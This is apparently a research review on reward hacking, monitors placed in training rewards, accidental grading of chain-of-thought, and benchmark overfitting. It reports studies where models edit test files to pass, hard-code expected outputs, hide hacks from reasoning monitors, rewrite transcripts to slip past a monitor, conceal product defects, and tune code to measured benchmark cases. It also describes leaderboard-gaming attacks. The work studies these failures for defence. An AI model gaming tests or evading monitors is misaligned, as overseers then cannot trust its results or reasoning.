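A better grader would draw new dates for every attempt and compare the function's answers with a reliable calendar. The calendar repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days, so a function that had memorised 100 dates would pass fewer than one test in a thousand. Someone who knew everything about this grader except which dates it would draw could do no better than write a correct function.

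The draws shouldn't be uniform, however. Only 97 of those days are 29 February, so a uniform grader would test a leap day about once in 1,500 draws, and a function that mishandled leap days would lose almost no reward. As with the security review, a rare check needs a heavy penalty or a higher rate. The simplest fix is to test every attempt on a few leap days and on 29 February 1900, which a correct function should reject.

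Sometimes a model can tamper with the grader. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles with a test file they could edit, and rewarded them when the tests passed. Two of eight models learned to cheat during reward training. One of them replaced the target number with a number it could reach. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and trained them on the same reward again. One of these models then cheated on 96% of the puzzles by making the test file approve everything.

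Someone who fully understood this reward would have cheated too, so the fix is to base the reward on running an untouched copy of the tests on the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues had such a check but used it only to measure the cheating, so their experiment doesn't show how the models would have behaved if the check had determined the reward.

### What concealment still buys

The most useful experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, with the tests visible to one copy and hidden from the other. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this.

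In the closest experiment, reported in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained models on mathematics problems with or without a hint in the prompt that gave away the answer. The model trained with hints learned to copy them and failed when the hint was missing or wrong. This suggests that a model with the tests in its prompt might learn to copy expected outputs instead of programming, although a test file usually gives away less than a complete answer.

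Models copy visible examples. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 700 programs written by a model trained with reinforcement learning, in which 56 had hard-coded sample inputs and outputs and 4 produced a constant or some other crude guess. Only one of these 60 passed the hidden tests, and it also contained a correct general method. The hidden tests were used for evaluation, but a reward based on them would have given almost nothing for this kind of copying. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) guards against the same problem in training by leaving out problems whose only test already appears in the question.

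Hiding tests can deprive an honest programmer of useful information. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares coding agents working with and without visible tests of behaviour that had to keep working. Seeing the tests raised the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points, partly because the tests revealed names and conventions that later requests depended on. A designer who hides the tests should therefore put such details in the specification.

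Concealment also delays exploitation, because a model that can't read about a flaw has to find it by chance. Suppose a judge accepts some absurd answer 60% of the time, and the model makes 256 attempts per step, as in the runs of Lyu and colleagues. In their main runs, exploitation set in after an answer had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. A model that gives the absurd answer once in 10,000 attempts would take about 15,000 steps to earn 234 rewards, while one that has read about the flaw and tries it once in 20 attempts would take about 30. Both figures are rough and probably too high, because they assume a constant rate, and the answer becomes more common as it earns rewards.

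If the learner would need longer than the training run to find a flaw in the reward, hiding the flaw works as well as fixing it. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in 300 steps when they left the model's natural habits alone. But a designer can't rely on this for the next model, which may have been trained on more text about graders or picked up the habit of exploiting them from its fine-tuning data. Once a model exploits a flaw regularly, very little training is enough to make it do so in nearly every answer. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model initially exploited its checker in 56.2% of its answers. After 320 scored attempts, it did so in 97.8%, and the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%.

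## What happens to a monitor once it is used in training?

Another way to discourage reward hacking is to lower the reward whenever a monitor, a system that looks for misconduct, raises a flag. Many monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This can expose cheating that is hard to see in the answer. For example, a coding model may write that it will copy the expected outputs. But once flags lower the reward, the monitor is part of the reward rule that the model learns to fit.

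### Two ways to avoid a flag

Suppose the date model sometimes cheats by hard-coding the expected answers. Passing the tests adds 1 point, and a flag from the monitor subtracts 1. In a group of eight attempts, two pass honestly and six pass by cheating, and the monitor flags four of the cheats. The four flagged attempts score 0 and the other four score 1, so the average is 0.5. The honest attempts and the unflagged cheats get the same multiplier, +0.5, and the update makes both more likely.

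Which of them grows faster depends on how common each is and how much it earns. If a model has one logit for each option, the average change in an option's logit is

α × its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the model starts by cheating openly 69% of the time, working honestly 30% of the time and cheating without being flagged 1% of the time. Honest functions pass half the time, so they earn 0.5 on average. Open cheating earns 0 and unflagged cheating earns 1, so the average reward is 0.16. The logit for honest work then rises by 0.102α and the logit for unflagged cheating by only 0.0084α.

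At first the penalty seems to work, because honest work gains about 12 times as fast as unflagged cheating. But once open cheating has almost disappeared, honest work earns roughly the average reward, while unflagged cheating earns twice as much. From then on, each update, on average, makes unflagged cheating more common relative to honest work. A run that stops early might leave a mostly honest model, while a longer run with the same reward might not.

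As with the security review, a heavier penalty can make up for infrequent detection, but no penalty affects cheating that the monitor never flags. The agent in that example could not influence which episodes the grader would check, whereas the date model's own text helps determine whether the monitor raises a flag.

### Experiments with a monitor in the reward

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers found that a monitor that read the chain of thought detected reward hacking on agentic coding tasks better than one that saw only actions and outputs. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) summarise the result as showing that penalising the model in this way can suppress the visible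 evidence of hacking faster than the hacking itself.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to pass the tests it could see on short programming problems while avoiding detection by a monitor of its reasoning. Separate tests that had no part in the reward showed that 86.3% of its answers were hacks. The monitor caught 1.4% of those hacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other answers, so it was slightly more likely to flag an answer that wasn't a hack than one that was. The researchers chose this version of the model because it hacked often and concealed it, so the figures show how bad the problem can get rather than what is typical.

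Zhou and Tao tested several monitors in the same kind of setting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 400 Python problems with three tests each. The model could see one test and earned its reward by passing it, so the easiest way to cheat was to hard-code that test's answer. The other two tests were hidden and never affected training. A solution that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as a hack.

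One of the monitors was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Two others estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because a hard-coded answer is available from the start. Zhou and Tao first tried the monitors on 256 stored answers. Given a random hack and a random honest answer, the probe gave the hack the higher suspicion score 78% of the time, and the other two did so 75% and 73% of the time. A fourth monitor, a language model used as a judge, did no better than chance, so they left it out of the training.

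They then trained the model three times with each monitor in the reward, changing only the random seed.

| Monitor in the reward | Hacks, run 1 | Hacks, run 2 | Hacks, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 98% | | |
| Probe | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Early answer, checked at five points | 16% | 94% | 88% |
| Early answer, checked at one point | 93% | 13% | 9% |

The median suspicion score ended at zero in all six runs with the early-answer monitors. Someone who saw only the median could not have distinguished the run with 9% hacks from the run with 94%. The average score was no more informative. Among the three runs with the one-point monitor, the run with the most hacks had the lowest average, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the other two.

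Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at the end of the model's code, but the training program read it a little later, after an extra question and answer. There, the score was practically zero from the first recorded step and hardly varied. The model therefore had nothing to evade, and these three runs amounted to training without a monitor.

The early-answer penalties may have done some good. Hacking stayed below 17% in three of the six runs that used them, and it took over in all four runs without a working monitor. However, even if the penalties had no effect, all three milder runs would fall among those six by chance about one time in six. Zhou and Tao also chose training settings where earlier research had found hacking to be common, so their result is poor evidence about how often such penalties fail. It is still good evidence that a low score from the training monitor can't establish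 that the penalties worked, since the hidden tests were needed to find that out.

A model can sometimes evade a monitor by revising its work, without any change to its weights. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the system that monitors the company's reinforcement learning for misconduct. That system caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to rate them a severe issue. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks that the system reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. With one attempt, the model lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold.

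Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor, so it considers the second test unrealistically harsh. If a developer did train against it, the model would get much less informative feedback on each attempt, a single number instead of written reasons, but it would have far more than 50 attempts.

### Scoring only the answer

As a safeguard, OpenAI researchers proposed training only against monitors that see the output but not the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that this training can still make the reasoning less informative, and identifies two causes.

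The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too.

The other follows from the update formula. An attempt consists of some reasoning z and then an output o, and its log-probability is the sum of the two parts. The update is therefore

change in weights = α × r × [∇log p(z) + ∇log p(o given z)]

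The grader scores only the output o, but its score r also multiplies the gradient for the reasoning z. If safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking outputs, the update makes that reasoning more likely, even though it is hidden from the grader.

A research note that preceded the paper, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* (2025), describes a remedy for each cause. To limit generalisation, a developer can train two separate models, one that writes the reasoning and one that reads it and writes the output. For the second cause, the developer can split the reward into a part for completing the task and a penalty for how the output looks, and leave the penalty out of the update for the reasoning:

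change in weights = α × [r_task × ∇log p(z) + (r_task + r_penalty) × ∇log p(o given z)]

The reasoning is then rewarded only for helping with the task. The conference paper reports that its two remedies together improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance, compared with ordinary training. In the earlier note, which tested only the separate models, the benefit varied widely from run to run. Training also took about 30% longer.

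In the note's main experiment, Qwen3-4B had to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit it to a checking program. The researchers had altered the stored answer so that the correct size would fail, and the model could pass only by reading the stored answer or changing the program. Every pass was therefore cheating, so no judge was needed to detect it.

When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the outputs, it almost vanished from the reasoning as well, and the model passed as often as before. The model may simply have become less likely to use those two words anywhere, so in other runs the researchers used a language model as a judge to penalise outputs that mentioned reading the checking program. Such mentions became rarer in both the outputs and the reasoning, even though the penalty never depended on the reasoning. The model passed 82.6% of the time, compared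 with 93.8% without the penalty. A run four times as long reached 87%, so the drop may shrink with more training.

Readers of the note raised two limits on what it shows. First, a model this small may not distinguish much between its reasoning and its output, in which case we should expect some spillover. Second, the model could use the answer without writing down that it had read the checking program, so leaving this out did little to hinder it. Cheating that takes many steps of written reasoning may be much harder to keep out of the text.

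### Training that makes reasoning easier to monitor

Reward training doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small models through 800 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They tested the models on questions with added hints. A separate model, the monitor, read their reasoning and judged whether a hint had influenced each answer. The monitorability score is the share of influenced answers the monitor caught, multiplied by the share of other answers it correctly judged uninfluenced, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

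In the first 300 steps, the score rose by between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from -0.04 to +0.09. The early gains are slightly overstated because they use the best checkpoint in the period. Training on detailed instruction-following tasks helped most. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.54 when its training left out these tasks and at 0.64 when it had a final stage devoted to them. Training on science questions made the same model considerably less monitorable on code.

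The monitor had no influence on the reward, so the test was independent of the training signal, but it is less certain what the test measured. Xiong and colleagues link the gains to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the reasoning. A model that attends more to its prompt may just mention more of the prompt's contents, including the hints.

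Anwar and colleagues tried to improve monitorability directly, without using a monitor. Their method samples several attempts at the same prompt and rewards reasoning that is specific to the output that followed it:

reward = [log p(output given its own reasoning) − log (average p(output given each attempt's reasoning))] / length of output

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning, and probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the reasoning from three other attempts. The four probabilities average 0.3, so the bracket is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning were so vague that it fitted every output equally well, the bracket would be zero. A model could also score well by inventing a private code between its reasoning and its outputs. To discourage this, the method adds a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning.

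Anwar and colleagues applied the method to the model that had learned to conceal its hacks. Over five runs, the average share of answers that were hacks fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share that were fully correct rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining hacks, up from 1.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of other answers. Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%, mostly because the model hacked less. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of hacks but raised false alarms on 20.1% of other answers.

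They also repaired a customer-service model that had learned to hide product defects. The model had read synthetic documents stating that its reasoning was monitored and that it would be shut down if the monitor caught it. Its reasoning then became less revealing, although no reward had ever depended on that reasoning. Beliefs about a grader can similarly change a model's behaviour before any update. The method raised the share of deceptive answers that the monitor detected from 39.5% to 93.1% and reduced outright denials of a defect from 55.6% to 24.5%.

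These tests were also independent of the training signal. The method used neither the monitor's verdicts nor any labels of good and bad behaviour, and for the programming problems the researchers checked the results with a fixed monitor and hidden tests. They have not yet shown that the improvement survives another round of training against a monitor.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, included a monitor in the training reward, but they rewarded disclosure instead of penalising it. Their training tasks add something to the prompt that might sway the answer, such as a tentative solution or a reason to deceive. One call to a judge model checks whether the answer went in the direction the addition favoured, and another checks whether the reasoning openly gives the addition as a reason. The model being trained gets 4 points if both are true, loses 2 if only one is,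 and gets 0 if neither is.

This rule rewards a model for stating its reasons, whereas a penalty for flags rewards it for leaving them out, so the update here favours more open reasoning. But the rule fails the full-knowledge check from the previous section. If the prompt gives a reason to deceive, someone who knew the rule would deceive and admit it in the reasoning, because that earns 4 points and an honest answer that ignored the pressure earns nothing. Fu and colleagues also tried two methods without this reward, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has extra instructions to explain the role of the addition.

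Fu and colleagues evaluated all three methods on twelve tasks from a separate benchmark. They used three models as monitors, none of which had been the judge during reinforcement learning. A model might have given the same answer without the addition, so they calculated upper and lower limits for how often a monitor catches answers that the addition caused. Suppose the addition pressures a model to deceive, and the model deceives 80% of the time with it and 20% of the time without it. The pressure then caused at least three quarters of the deceptive answers. If the monitor flags 75% of the deceptive answers as influenced by the pressure, it catches between 67% and 100% of those that the pressure caused.

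Three methods, three trained models and three monitors gave 27 comparisons. The score based on the upper limit rose in all 27, and the score based on the lower limit rose in 26, though some gains were tiny. The largest gain was for Mistral Small after reinforcement learning, from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100.

This test was only partly independent of the training, because it used new questions and monitors but measured the same kind of disclosure that the training had encouraged. Fu and colleagues did not test models instructed to conceal their reasons or evade a monitor. A model that usually volunteers its reasons may still withhold them when it is discouraged from sharing them.

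### When the grader sees the reasoning by accident

A developer must separately decide whether to train on a monitor at all, and if it decides against it, it also has to keep the reasoning away from its graders. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", with a possible exception for methods that improve safety by scoring reasoning steps. Anthropic (2025) said in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

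In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. The error was confined to graphical interface tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

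Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so it was probably not relying on hidden meanings in the wording. But the test can't show whether the model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning.

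Anthropic had made this kind of error before. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the first error, and that similar lapses could be disastrous with more capable models. It also credits Anthropic for disclosing the errors, and notes that the company's case for the model's safety did not rely much on the chain of thought.

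Redwood Research thinks that inspecting the exact input to the grader in 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. But if an error affects 0.01% of episodes, a sample of that size would miss it 99% of the time.

Redwood Research also proposes an automated check that could run at scale. A program would take stored episodes, change only the reasoning, and rerun the reward code. If the reward changes, the reasoning must be reaching the grader somehow. This directly tests whether the reward depends on the reasoning, without anyone having to find the faulty line of code.

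The check works best when the reward code is deterministic, because any change in the score then proves that the edit affected it. A language model acting as grader may give a different score each time, so the edit's effect has to be distinguished from that variation. Suppose repeated scores for the same episode have a standard deviation of 1 point. Detecting an average shift of 0.1 points at twice its standard error would take about 800 pairs of scores, and detecting a shift of 0.01 points would take about 80,000. The edits also have to include things that a grader might react to, because rewording a routine calculation would not reveal a grader that lowers the score only when the model's reasoning admits to cheating.

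Effects this small became a practical concern when OpenAI disclosed a similar accident. A new automated system had found that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, said it could not rule out effects harder to measure, and kept its policy against grading reasoning.

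Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores changed little during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its monitorability score had not fallen. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes.

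The review describes a kind of damage that this evidence would not reveal. Suppose that the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader lowered the score only in those episodes. That would be about 15 episodes in a million, too few to show up in the graders' average scores. In a large enough run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, and nobody would find out that it had ever had that goal. Redwood Research estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident suppressed this or other worrying statements.

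It considers two other influences at least as worrying as the accident. One is spillover from graders that score only outputs, and the other is training on text from earlier models whose reasoning was already unreliable. Changing the reasoning and recomputing the reward would not reveal either one, because in both cases the reward may not depend on the reasoning.

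## How long does a held-out test stay secret?

The hidden tests that exposed failing monitors never changed the models' weights. But developers also use such tests to choose among finished models. The tests then influence which weights people end up using, although much more slowly than a reward would.

### The best of 1,000 equal models

Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, each with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. On a test of 100 questions, their scores will have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 scores will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or about 66%. On 100 new questions, the model with that score should get about 50%.

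Choosing one of 1,000 models reveals at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) of information about the test. At one bit per score, a training run as long as Kimi's could reveal over a thousand times as much. The inflation also grows slowly with the number of models. The best of ten would score about 58%, and the best of a million about 74%. A longer test reduces the inflation more. With 10,000 questions, the best of 1,000 models would score only about 51.6%.

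*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites research showing that companies tried up to 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing one. If all 27 were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Real models differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine, but the same test can't show how much.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if a choice based on the test conveys at most k bits about it, the choice can make a misleading result at most 2^k times as likely. A single model with a true rate of 50% has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of scoring 66% or more on 100 questions. Ten bits can multiply that chance by about 1,000, so a score of 66% is weak evidence that the chosen model's true rate is above 50%. On 1,000 questions, the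 chance of scoring even 60% or more is about 1 in 7 billion. Ten bits can raise that only to about 1 in 7 million, so a chosen model with that score would almost certainly be better than 50%.

### Building on earlier scores

The 1,000 models were all built before any of them was tested. Developers more often look at one result and then decide what to build next. This is called adaptive reuse, and it can reveal far more about the test from the same number of scores.

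*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack. On a test of 100 true-or-false questions, an attacker submits 1,000 random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question the way most of the kept sheets do. The kept sheets average about 54%, but their majority vote gets about 97% of the questions right, because the sheets' differing errors largely cancel out. The method does no better than chance on new questions. It works on this test because the attacker has learned whether each of the 1,000 sheets scored above 50%, which is 1,000 yes/no facts about an answer key of only 100 bits.

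An honest analyst can make the same mistake. Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and set half aside as a holdout set. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The analyst had used the holdout set both to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

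### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can inspect the training data freely. For the holdout data, it works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to measure, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the holdout set.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, Thresholdout returns the training value.
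4. Otherwise it returns the holdout value with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is about 1 point and a classifier scores 80% on the training set and 79.5% on the holdout set. The analyst gets back the training score, 80%, and learns only that the two scores are close. If the scores were 90% and 78%, the analyst would get a number near 78% and use up one unit of the budget.

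Most answers reveal so little that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of queries that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy. Noise is more useful here than it was for hiding a reward rule, because the analyst wants to know how well a classifier does in general and has no legitimate need to know about individual data points in the holdout set.

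Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is for competitions with a public leaderboard. It stores the best score so far and reports a new one only when a submission beats it by more than a set step, say 1 point. If the best score is 70% and a new submission gets 70.6%, the Ladder reports 70% again. If the submission gets 71.4%, the Ladder rounds to the nearest step and reports 71%, which becomes the new best. With a step of 1 point, the reported score can change only about 100 times, even over a million submissions.

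Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n. Under their attack, the error of ordinary leaderboard scores grows like √(k/n). They simulated the attack on 4,000 hidden labels, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The ordinary scores soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from picking the best of k random guesses. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a photo competition through the Ladder, and the ranking hardly changed. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder itself can overfit severely when the test set is small.

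### The record so far

Ordinary practice has been much less harmful than these attacks. Competitions on the platform Kaggle show contestants their scores on one part of the test data, the public test set, and use another part only once, to decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Where contestants had overfitted at all, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The clearest exceptions had unusual test data. One public test set had only 90 examples, another competition's data came from only seven people, and a third competition had not divided its data at random.

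Public scores can still mislead individual contestants. In a Higgs boson detection competition with almost 2,000 participants, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had been adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

Researchers have also built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that had been reused for years. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the new images, but models that had improved on the old test mostly improved on the new one too, according to the summary in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). If researchers had merely been fitting the old test, those improvements should have disappeared on the new one.

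Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. An experiment by Bertran and colleagues supports this. They had AI agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, using feedback from a hidden validation set. Some agents received full scores, and others learned only whether each submission beat the best so far. On separate test data, the second group did as well as the first or slightly better on all eight tasks.

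Bertran and colleagues limited the one-bit runs to 50 submissions and 7 improvements. The seventh improvement can come about in roughly 14 million ways, so the record of improvements up to that point contains less than 24 bits. On the five classification tasks, this was enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that scores were within 0.6 to 2.5 points of their true values, depending on the task and the number of improvements. The scores differed from those on separate data by at most 1.9 points.

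The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise their score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data.

### When there are many ways to win

The Ladder relies on a single ranking. Language model benchmarks often report results on several tasks, and users may weight them differently. Suppose model A gets 10% of answers wrong on task 1 and 90% on task 2, model B gets 40% wrong on both, and model C gets 90% wrong on task 1 and 10% on task 2. With equal weights, B is best and C improves on neither A nor B. But C is best for someone who cares only about task 2, so a leaderboard useful to that person must reveal something about C.

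*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) calculates how large a test must be, in the worst case, to report the best score so far accurately over k submissions, for any weighting of the criteria. The required size grows like log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but like √k once the number of criteria is itself of order log k. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k and multiplies √k by about 32. The √k growth remains even if the leaderboard reveals only which model is approximately best, without its score.

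They then attacked four real language model benchmarks using stored results. Each submission was a router, a rule that sends each question to one of two existing models, initially at random. After thousands of submissions, the attacker combined the promising routers by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard showed only new records in the total score. In the other, it showed a router's scores on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on one.

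| Benchmark | Score gap, total only | Score gap, all tasks | False winners, total only | False winners, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |
| Average | 4.1 | 8.4 | 49% | 95% |

The score gap is the largest difference between the best published total and the best total on separate questions at any point during the attack. The figures are 90th percentiles over 250 trials, so nine trials in ten had a gap no larger than the one shown. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the separate ones. No router ever ranked first on the separate questions.

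These attacks were meant only to inflate the score, and they used 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But their results give less reason to expect that benchmarks with many scores will hold up as well as single-score competitions have.

They also extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a submission only if it clearly beats everything kept so far under some weighting of the criteria, and it adds noise to what it reveals. Restricting the weightings also helps. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, the penalty for adaptivity reaches √k only when the number of criteria is on the order of k, but this restriction prevents users from asking which model is best overall.

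### A search with one final check

A search program can game a test without an attacker if it selects hard enough. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, speed up graphics chip programs for ten scientific tasks and twelve cryptographic ones. In each round, the model proposed a new version, and the search measured its speed and correctness in a few configurations, such as different problem sizes. The search kept the new version only if the score improved. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final program once in a configuration held out from the search.

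The searches produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the original in the measured configurations. For 16 of them (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Nobody had told the models to game the test, and the task descriptions required programs that worked for any configuration.

Gallego found that in nine of the sixteen cases, the program had become tuned to the measured configurations at the expense of others. In one cryptographic task, for example, every measured configuration set a parameter called the degree to 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value, which it described as the benchmark case, and left a slower path for everything else. Its program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original in the measured configurations and 0.90 times as fast in the held-out one, where the degree was 3.

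Two other programs gave wrong results in the held-out configuration. One of them had been 36.5 times as fast as the original in the measured configuration. Three used general strategies that suited only the measured data. The remaining two were harmless, because the hardware allowed no further speedup in the held-out configuration.

Reading the code would not have caught every problem. Another of Opus 4.7's programs contained no special case for the measured configurations, yet it was 2.10 times as fast as the original in those configurations and only 0.34 times as fast in the held-out one. Checking only for correct results would have missed eight of the nine tuned programs, which gave correct results in the held-out configuration but ran slower than the original.

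The final check was informative because the search never received its results. But three of the cryptographic task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration, and four winning programs contained special code for it. All four passed the check, running about 4 to 16 times as fast as the original, so they count as successes in the 30% failure rate.

Gallego then reran the three tasks with and without the disclosed details. Without them, all four kinds of special code disappeared. The overall pass rate stayed about the same, so the disclosure had not helped everywhere, but it mattered where the held-out configuration needed different arithmetic. GPT-5.5's program for one such task was 2.31 times as fast as the original when the details were disclosed and 0.68 times as fast when they were not.

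Removing the details isn't enough if a model can guess them. Models wrote special code for a standard hash width that they could have learned from public documents. The most reliable held-out conditions were ones that no model could look up or list, such as an unusual distribution of input data. Problem sizes like 1,536 also helped, because the models had tuned their programs for powers of two.

The study used one chip and one search per model and task, so the 30% figure is imprecise. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one of the original gains did not recur.

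### How much can leaked bits inflate a score?

Gallego also gives a formula for the damage that feedback can do. Suppose a search receives k bits of feedback from a test of N independent items, whose scores have a range of B. Then, except with probability β, the measured score exceeds the true one by at most

B × √[((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)]

The reasoning is the same as for the limit from Dwork and colleagues. With k bits of feedback, a search can reach at most about 2^k different programs, and a large enough test will be accurate for all of them at once.

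For 10 bits, 100 questions and a β of 5%, the limit is 23 percentage points. The winning score among the 1,000 equal models was inflated by about 16 points, which is within that limit. The majority-vote attack used 1,000 bits, which puts the limit above 100 points, too high to restrict how much a score can be inflated.

Gallego's searches typically measured only three configurations. Even if the models had learned one bit per round for ten rounds, the limit on the score's error would have been 133% of the full range of scores. Guaranteeing the score to within 10% of the range would have required about 530 configurations. But the feedback included exact speeds, which raises that number to about 67,000.

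The limit can't be much lower in general. Gallego proves that a search can inflate its score at the same rate, in proportion to √(k/N), even if it learns only which of two programs scored higher. The proof assumes that programs can recognise individual test items. The method achieves very little if no item is likely enough for the search to guess.

### Leaks that bypass the score

The formula covers only information that reaches developers or models through test results. The answers themselves can get out in several other ways.

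Documents can disclose held-out tests, as Gallego's task descriptions did. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) reports a similar leak in its own benchmark, where descriptions and error messages gave away answers such as "11 eggs". It recommends searching everything the model can read for the correct values in the checking program.

Test questions can also enter a model's training data. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites audits that found leakage of 1% to 45% in popular question-answering benchmarks. Rewording or translating a question can hide it from the filters developers use to remove test questions.

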